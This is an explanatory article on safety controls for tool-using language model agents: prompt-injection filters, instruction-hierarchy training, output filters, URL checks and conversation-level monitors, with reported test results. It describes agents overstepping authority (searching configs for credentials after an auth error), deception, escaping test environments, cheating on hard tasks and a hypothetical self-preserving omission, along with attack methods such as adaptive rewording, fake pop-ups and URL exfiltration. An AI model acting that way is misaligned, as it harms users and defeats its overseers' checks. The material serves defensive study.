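# Safety controls for multi-turn and tool-using language model agents

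## How a tool-using language model agent works and where it can go wrong

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It requests an action from other software, receives the result and makes its next request, until it returns a final answer. Unlike a chatbot, which can only return text, an agent built on the same model can search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or make purchases, often taking dozens of steps before a person looks at the outcome. Coding agents first appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications had reached an annual rate of $34 billion by September 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion in 2025.

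A safety check on a chatbot can focus on the text it produces. But an agent can do harm through a step that looks ordinary, such as sending a well-written email to the wrong person, and recognising the harm often requires knowing what the user asked for and what the agent read along the way. Developers therefore place controls around agents at several points, from filters on incoming text to logs that people read afterwards, and what each control can catch depends on its position in the loop.

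### The agent loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code around the model. The model interprets language and proposes steps. The harness builds the model's prompt, runs the tools, stores the history and checks results. *Trustworthy agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, also counts the tools and the environment (the files, websites and systems within reach) as parts of the agent, because a well-trained model can still do damage through an overly permissive tool or an exposed system.

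The model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other code carries it out (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from a system message (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, and a user message with the request. Here the tools are one that searches the mailbox and one that sends email.
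2. The model outputs a tool call that names the search tool and gives the search terms. Nothing has touched the mailbox yet.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the matching emails to the history as a tool message.
4. The harness queries the model again with the whole history. The emails are now part of the context, the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The model outputs a second tool call, this time for the sending tool, with the manager's address and the finished summary.
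5. The harness sends the email and adds a confirmation to the history.
6. The harness queries the model once more. This output contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the summary has gone out, and the loop ends.

The trajectory is the complete record of messages, tool calls and results. Searching the mailbox only reads data, but sending the summary is a consequential action, meaning one that changes something or moves data out. When the model requests to send the summary, the harness can block the request before anything is sent.

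Real harnesses add features for long tasks. The harness in the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) measures the context after each tool result and, if it exceeds a set size, replaces older material with a shorter summary (compaction). It also loads records from earlier sessions (persistent memory) into the system prompt. Both features change the model's input without a new message from the user.

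### Instructions and data in one stream

Costa and colleagues note that the harness turns the whole conversation into a single string of text each time it queries the model. That string can contain the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email. Tags mark the source of each part, and the model is supposed to use them to give system messages priority over user messages and to treat tool results as information, never as instructions.

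Models follow this ranking only loosely. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which tag surrounded a piece of text. They used the same web text in every tag, so the probes could only learn from the tags. They then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening that included a model's own reasoning. On average, the reasoning passages received an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the writing style outweighed the tags. This was one conversation on one model, but the researchers saw the same pattern in several models when they put text in a user's style inside tool tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes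 measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field as a command. No such guarantee exists for a language model, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

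OpenAI is more hopeful about the models, and in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. But for present systems, it recommends assuming that some attacks will get through and limiting what they can achieve, which is close to David C's advice.

### Where the harm comes from

Writers often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by giving forbidden technical help. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the user is usually the victim. A control that checks every action against the user's wishes can therefore work well against prompt injection while doing nothing to stop a jailbreak, because the user wants the model to break the rules.

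The line between jailbreaks and prompt injections is not always clear. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case that fits neither definition well. In an internal exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a harmful request buried among routine steps, and the employee gave it to a coding agent. In 24 of 25 repeats, the agent sent secret credentials to an outside address. The attacker wrote the instructions, but they reached the agent as the user's own message, so checking them against the user's intent would not reveal a conflict.

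Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product in which a classifier (a model that labels texts or actions) does much of the approving that the user would otherwise do. Besides prompt injection, the article gives three reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent pursues the user's goal by means the user did not authorise. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in everyday use may differ.

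An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about the facts, usually about what an action will affect. For example, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported a more damaging case, in which the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes.

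Evidence about misaligned models, which pursue a goal of their own, is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not currently see this in practice. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list from a nonprofit evaluator, contains 25 cases that combine overreach with some deception, and in 5 cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Such deception does not show that the agent had a goal of its own. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that the two companies put much of the blame for their agents getting out of test environments on operational slips and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated. Scientific American concluded that a broad goal and real access are enough to cause damage. For anyone choosing controls, whether an agent conceals its actions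 probably matters more than whether it is misaligned, because an agent that misreports its steps defeats every check that relies on its own account.

The email task can go wrong in each of these ways, and the first sign turns up in a different place each time.

| Source of harm | How it might look in the email task | Where a sign first appears |
|---|---|---|
| User seeking forbidden help | The user wants the summary in order to blackmail a colleague | The user's messages, perhaps only over several turns |
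| Prompt injection | An outside email tells the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger | The search result |
| Overeager model | The assistant opens a locked archive with a password it came across in another email | The tool call that uses the password |
| Honest mistake | Two managers share a first name and the summary goes to the wrong one | The address in the sending call |
| Model with its own goal | The summary omits an email that proposes replacing the assistant | Possibly only a comparison of the summary with the emails |

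### Where a control can act

A filter on incoming text can inspect each email before it enters the context. This is the natural place to look for planted instructions, but it does nothing to stop an email from going to the wrong manager's address. A check on the whole conversation can detect a purpose that the user has spread over many innocent-looking messages. A check on the proposed action runs after the model requests the action and before the harness executes it, when the harness has the exact recipient and text. This check can stop a bad email whatever the cause, if it can identify the email as bad.

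Data-flow controls are based on where data came from and where it is about to go. OpenAI observes that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Costa and colleagues label each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may see it. Once an untrusted email is in the context, the harness can block anything from being sent to an outside address without having to determine whether the email contains an attack.

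Memory needs its own protection because a planted instruction that reaches a stored record can re-enter the context weeks after the original email has left it. The last safeguard is review after the event, which cannot take back a sent message but can expose an attack that is still being prepared. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls in a log may be an early warning.

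### Controls by probability and controls by code

Either a trained model or ordinary code can make the decision at any of these points. Probabilistic controls make a bad outcome less likely. Examples are a classifier that scans emails, training the agent's model to ignore planted instructions, and a system message that tells it to be careful. A deterministic control is code that applies a fixed condition, such as a permission rule that allows, denies or holds a tool call, or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Anthropic describes model-level measures as shaping what an agent tends to do without changing what it is able to do. Many products combine the two kinds of control, with code that blocks an action whenever a classifier's score passes a threshold, though the classifier's score can still be wrong.

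Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend deterministic controls wherever somebody can state the desired property outside the model. Their working rule is that untrusted text may supply evidence or a draft but should never authorise an action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies that deploy agents to use sandboxes and minimal access rights in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

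A fixed rule works only where somebody can state the condition it should enforce. A rule against emailing anyone outside the company is easy to write, and it stops the stranger from receiving private mail. But it still lets the agent send the summary to the wrong manager, and it blocks the email to the right manager if she uses an outside address. Nobody can write "send only what the user would want sent" as a fixed condition, so a model or a person has to make that judgement.

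### Four measures

A control's false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. For auto mode, Anthropic reports a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions and a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The 17% represents about nine missed actions, and because the sample is so small, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

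The share of blocks that are justified also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions, a control with auto mode's rates would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It normally describes the whole system, whereas a false negative rate describes one control. If a filter misses the planted email, the attack can still fail because the model ignores the instruction or a rule stops the sending. The attack success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. Anthropic puts the success rate of prompt injection against its Claude Opus 4.7 model, on one benchmark, at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which the attacker revises in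 response to the defence. Repetition alone could explain a rise of that size, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. The rate also depends on what counts as success, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against equating a jailbreak that yields unsafe text with an agent that sends an unauthorised email.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes with the control switched on. Without this measure, a bad design can look good on the others. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Utility can't be calculated from the false positive rate alone, because it also depends on what happens after a wrongful block. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, and assuming that errors are independent, a task with 100 checked actions would have at least one wrongful block about a third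 of the time. If a block ends the session, about a third of such tasks would be cut short. If the harness returns the refusal to the agent and the agent finds another route, as auto mode allows, the block may add only a single retry.

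## Screening text and training models to ignore planted instructions

A stranger's email can contain instructions meant to redirect an assistant. Before the model reads the email, the harness can scan it for planted instructions or mark it as untrusted. The developer can also train the model to ignore such instructions, and code can check the model's output. Scanning, marking and training all depend on a pattern or a model reacting correctly to words that the attacker chose and can keep rewriting. Checking output is easier when the code looks for something fixed, such as a known password.

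### Classifiers on incoming text

An input classifier gives one piece of text a score or a label, such as clean or injected. It checks the user's prompt for forbidden requests and attempts to override the developer's rules, and it checks tool results for planted instructions. Anthropic, for example, scans all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that open-source detectors rely on hand-written patterns, lookups against a store of past attacks, and trained classifiers. Pattern matching is fast and precise for the phrases listed but misses paraphrases. Lookups miss attacks unlike any in the store. The classifiers are small language models fine-tuned on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. They handle paraphrases better but tend to flag legitimate text about prompt injection, so an assistant with such a filter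 might block its user's security newsletter.

Munirathinam developed a detector called prompt-shield and tested its pattern-matching component on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler ones that lacked such wording. A newer component, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, scored perfectly on Munirathinam's own synthetic benchmark but caught none of 30 attacks in freshly generated business documents. Combined with the pattern-matching component and one other detector, it caught 22 of the 30, though the reported scores imply that the combination also flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents.

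Some detectors look for an injection's effect on the model instead of its wording. DataSentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret string after reading the text, and MELON compares the agent's tool calls with those from a separate comparison run. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an injection can evade both checks if it lets the model complete its normal routine first.

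After an alarm, the harness can withhold the text, end the run, or pass the text on with a warning, as the injection probe in Anthropic's auto mode does. Withholding the text is safer if the alarm is right, but if the alarm is false, the agent may be unable to finish the user's task. A warning does less damage after a false alarm, but it leaves the model that the attacker is trying to mislead to decide how to treat the text.

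### Why a good injection is hard to spot

In March 2026, OpenAI argued that defences can't rely only on filtering inputs, because the most effective injections have come to resemble social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists some routine tasks. It also tells the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system, and says the assistant is fully authorised to do so. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process.

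Little in this email's wording suggests an attack, since companies do have compliance systems and do send lists of tasks. The email is an attack because its claim of authorisation is false, and a filter that receives only the text cannot check that claim. OpenAI therefore compares the filter's job to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. Giving the filter the user's request would help against emails with unrelated instructions, but this email was on the topic the user had asked about.

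OpenAI says filters usually miss such attacks but gives no detection rates, and the 50% figure comes from one email and one prompt. Still, Munirathinam's results are consistent with OpenAI's statement, since detection dropped by more than half when the attack was no longer obvious.

### Marking untrusted text

A harness can mark an email as external even without detecting whether it contains an attack. The simplest way is to wrap tool results in tags and instruct the model to treat everything inside them as data. Spotlighting, a group of methods from 2024, alters the text itself, for instance by putting a special character between the words or by encoding the passage, so that the mark is present throughout. Prompt sandwiching repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't read the attacker's words last.

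Marking adds little overhead and needs no retraining. However, it only works if the model follows the instruction that explains the mark, and He and colleagues point out that the untrusted text can steer the model away from that instruction. In one of their attacks, the text posed as an urgent alert that the agent had to process for its task, so the model could treat it as legitimate data and still do what the attacker wanted. Role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that tags are weak because models infer the source of a passage largely from its style.

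### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 as a policy for conflicts between instructions from different sources, together with training that teaches the policy to the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user, tool. They define the policy as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Then

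$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer forbids sending mail outside the company, the user wants a summary sent to the manager, and an email in the search results contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The developer's rule excludes every response that sends mail outside the company. Of the remaining responses, the user's request allows only those that send the manager a summary. None of these sends a copy to the outside address, so the model should ignore the instruction in the email.

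But if the stranger asks for a copy to go to somebody inside the company, some of the remaining responses do satisfy the email, and the formula read literally would have the model comply. The ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't determine whether a sentence in an email counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats that as a matter of context, giving the example of an email that is plain data in one conversation, while the same email in another implies a directive to share project details.

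Other researchers have worked on how many priority levels to use. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises reliance on a few role labels that developers fix during training, because agents draw on more sources than those labels can rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from platform rules down to tool outputs, so the model has to learn which level takes priority in each of ten pairs.

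Related work trains models to resist prompt injection. *StruQ* used reserved tokens to separate instructions from data, and trained the model to follow only instructions in the instruction section. *SecAlign* (2024) used inputs containing a planted instruction, and trained the model to prefer a response to the user's request over a response to the planted instruction. Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the tool results of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Against attacks fixed in advance, training reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2% and lowered utility from 89.7% to 87.6%.

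Guo and colleagues at OpenAI adapt the attacks to the model during training. Each task starts with a simple rule from a high-ranking role, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response follows the rule. An attacking model writes a message from a lower-ranking role, tests it on the current version of the model being trained (GPT-5-Mini), and revises it based on the results. The finished attack becomes a training example, and GPT-5-Mini receives a reward if its response passes the check.

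A model could collect most of these rewards by refusing everything. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left those tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on a separate set of safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Before the training, average robustness across 16 benchmarks was 84.1%. The gains on prompt injection varied a lot with the test: the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100% on an internal benchmark with fixed attacks, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with cash bounties and unlimited freedom to revise. (These attacks were on tasks of the kind used in training, and may not predict how an agent with a mailbox would hold up.)

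| System | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second copy of the model checking outputs | 7.1% | 0.2% |

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can still internally give too much weight to the lower-ranking request, and so follow an unsafe request instead of the system's rule.

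### When the attacker adapts

Tests with fixed attacks measure whether a defence recognises existing attacks. To test defences against attackers who can respond, He et al. ran fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences in AgentDojo, including Spotlighting, sandwiching, two trained classifiers and Meta-SecAlign. They compared the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged over the defences, the rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that the researchers selected as vulnerable. Still, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time even against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat.

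The researchers' explanation is that all these defences check, in some way, whether the incoming text resembles an injection. An attacker can reword an injection so that it no longer resembles one but still has the same goal. A classifier trained on commands may miss a request phrased as a noun, and a model trained to ignore commands may still act on a request written as a story in the past tense.

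Training on adaptive attacks isn't enough to solve this. When He and colleagues added attacks from an automated attacker to the training data, most of the new examples followed two templates. The trained model better resisted attacks that followed these templates, but the success rate of a family of attacks outside the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA rewards the attacker for variety and trains the defending model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.92% on one small model and 3.75% on another, and no attack exceeded 10%. This is a large improvement, though the results come from the method's designers. Checking calls against the user's request is also hard when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list that somebody else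 wrote, because the outside text is supposed to determine the actions.

Developers of larger models have also made progress. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content during training and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train automated attackers, which help the company find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals find them.

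How much these gains protect an agent depends on what it does and how often an attacker can try. VentureBeat reported figures from a February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

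### Agents that read screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots of web pages may also lack the information that would expose an attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. A button in the pop-up leads to an attacker's site or starts a harmful download, but its destination appears only in the page's code. They counted an attack as successful if the agent finished the harmful step, for instance by typing into the fake sign-in page.

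One type of agent saw only screenshots, and another also received a list of the page's clickable elements. After up to ten rounds of revision against each defence, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both types, averaged over 10 defence configurations for the first and 11 for the second. Revision explains only part of this, because the unrevised pages already succeeded around 90% of the time with no defence, and most defences barely changed that. Several of the defences had cut success to nearly zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups stated the malicious task openly. Revision made the most difference against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects the image, where success rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for the screenshot-only agent and from 15.9% to 80.6% for the other.

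The main agent ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial ones, so the absolute rates may not hold for products such as Claude or ChatGPT. The pages also worked unchanged on two other small models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack on the benchmark's fixed pages, but it raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other agent, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. Those rates would make an agent nearly useless on websites that open with a notice. The result also doesn't show whether the detector would stop a newly adapted attack.

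### Checks on the output

Output checks run after the model produces its text and before anyone receives it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared such a check with defences that act earlier. They put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second model, playing a user, tried to extract the secrets with ten attacks per round and developed the most successful ones further. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks.

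| Defence | Outcome in the longest runs |
|---|---|
| None | Complete leak within 25 rounds |
| Pattern filter and classifier on the input | Near-complete leak at round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Near-complete leak at round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Near-complete leak at round 84 |
| Priority ranking stated in the prompt | Near-complete leak at round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Near-complete leak at round 277 |
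| All defences except the output filter | Only minor fragments in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leak in 500 rounds |

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any response containing pieces of the system prompt. Only the two configurations that included it leaked nothing, including in 15,000 attacks over repeated runs. An input filter has to detect every way of asking for a password, while the output filter only has to check the response for the password itself. This check is a text comparison, so arguments that persuade the model don't affect it.

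But the result applies mainly to exact copies. A response that encoded a password, put spaces between its letters or described it in other words could get past the filter. The researchers also measured leaks by exact matching, so they would not have counted many of the leaks that the filter would miss. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both the filter and the scoring, and suggest adding a model that looks for paraphrase, which would bring back some of the uncertainty. The study also did not include attacks that build up over a conversation, and most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts altogether, and let a separate service use them on the agent's behalf, is sound despite these limitations.

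Nobody can list every string that must stay private in confidential material such as a mailbox. An agent can also send data out without showing the user any text. OpenAI addresses this with source-and-sink analysis, in which an attack needs both a source (a way in) and a sink (a dangerous capability). Many sources have to stay open because an agent that reads no outside text would be of little use. Controls on the sink can still prevent harm after an attacker has manipulated the model. OpenAI compares these controls to software that caps the refunds a customer service worker can give, because some customers will lie.

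Safe Url applies the idea to web addresses, which can carry data as well as a destination. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a link to a car search reveals to the search service that the user lives in London. An attacker can get the agent to load an address that contains private information, then read that information in the site's log. The user may notice nothing, because loading an image is enough to send the data.

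Safe Url checks a link's exact address against an index of public pages, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data, so the agent may load it. Otherwise, the system prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. This check does not depend on whether the page that suggested the link is trustworthy. A list of trusted sites would not reliably prevent data leaks. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

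OpenAI states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop the page from misleading the user. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that small leaks remain possible, because the choice of which public addresses to visit can carry information, and that the protection depends on every product team at OpenAI adopting it.

### Why keep filters that can fail

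None of the filters or training methods here can guarantee that an injection will fail, but they mean attackers need more attempts. In the red-teaming by Guo and colleagues, about one attempt in 67 succeeded against the original model, compared with about one in 250 after training and about one in 500 when the output monitor was added. More attempts also produce more of the failures that David C sees as an early warning. Many attackers will not adapt, so a filter that catches 92% of crude attacks is worth running even if a skilled attacker can evade it.

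Combining layers can also stop attacks that a single layer would miss. Deep and colleagues found that every component they tested alone eventually failed, but the combination without an output filter never leaked a whole secret and leaked fragments in only 23 of 5,000 attacks. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time with the model alone and 0% across 129 scenarios with two added layers, which scan incoming data and block dangerous actions. The zero is encouraging, but the true rate could still be above zero. If it were 2%, 129 independent trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time. Willison (2026) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack, with a claimed success rate of 80%, on the same model in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent.

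The harness should therefore stop or look more closely when a filter flags text, but keep its other checks on even when the filter finds nothing. If a clean scan switched off those checks, a single well-written email could get past all of them.

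## Judging whole conversations instead of single messages

A filter that checks one message at a time can approve every message in a conversation that ends in harm. Take a company assistant that must not reveal the company's unpublished quarterly revenue. A user asks three questions about the quarter, and the assistant gives three answers that its rules permit:

- The company spent $12 million on marketing.
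- Marketing accounted for 30% of total costs.
- Total costs came to 80% of revenue.

Dividing $12 million by 0.3 gives total costs of $40 million, and dividing that by 0.8 gives revenue of $50 million. No two of the answers are enough to work out the revenue. The forbidden figure never appears in the conversation, so an output filter like the one Deep and colleagues used to protect passwords would have nothing to block.

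Let $m_t$ be the $t$-th message. A single-message filter computes a risk score $f(m_t)$ from the latest message and blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. A conversation-level filter computes $F(m_1, \dots, m_t)$ from the whole history and has its own threshold $\theta$. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem as a harmful conversation in which

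$$\max_t f(m_t) < \tau \quad \text{but} \quad \max_t F(m_1, \dots, m_t) \geq \theta.$$

A better single-message filter would not solve this. The sentence about costs and revenue is the same text whether or not the user already has the other two figures, so $f$ must score it the same either way. The company then has to withhold the ratio from everyone or let some users work out the revenue. With $F$, it can withhold the ratio only from users who already have the other two figures.

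Combining the single-message scores doesn't help much either. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that an average of per-turn risk is inherently insufficient. If each revenue answer scores 0.1, so does the average. A sum would rise, but it would rise just as much for three harmless answers with the same scores. The filter has to account for how the answers fit together. For revenue, ordinary code could record the released figures and check whether they determine the total, but few harmful goals can be written as an equation, so most conversation-level filters are trained models.

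### Reading each reply in context

Anthropic moved from judging separate texts to judging conversations in its classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to get around that system. Users could scatter a forbidden request through a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question.

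The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then repeatedly scores the reply as the model generates it, using the conversation so far as context, and can stop the reply partway. It used about 50% more compute than the pair, so they added a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage triggers a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can flag many harmless exchanges.

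In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model has already produced these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score was a weighted combination of the probe (0.55) and the classifier (0.45).

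Training the probe raised a problem that affects any conversation-level filter: the label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but its opening may be harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe to suspect such openings. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at position $t$. Positions with low scores count for little, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without much penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

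Paid testers then tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost relative to old system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
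| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clear, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1%. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the old pair and the exchange classifier were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on the earlier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

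### Monitoring an agent's whole run

An agent can also carry out a harmful task in steps, without ever receiving the whole request at once. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated agent runs in which either the user had split a harmful task into three to thirteen innocuous requests or a tool result contained a prompt injection. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

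They also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. In one run, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late. The harm window runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal, which in this run is from message 25 to message 68.

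| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks first flagged in the harm window | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, read alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| Intent of the tasks, given the whole history | 95.6% | 16.6% | No threshold met the 10% limit |
| Agent's latest action, given the whole history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotes that another model picks from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

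Adding the history cut the share of split tasks the monitor missed from about 22% to 4%. Without the history, the monitor still caught most split tasks, probably because some steps were harmful on their own and because it read the agent's messages, which can reveal a purpose that the user's requests hide.

But access to the history was not enough to detect injections. Given the same history, the monitor that judged the intent of the tasks performed close to chance, while the one that judged the agent's latest action caught nearly all of them. The intent monitor detected slightly more split requests, so a developer who tested only against those might choose it and leave the agent exposed to planted emails.

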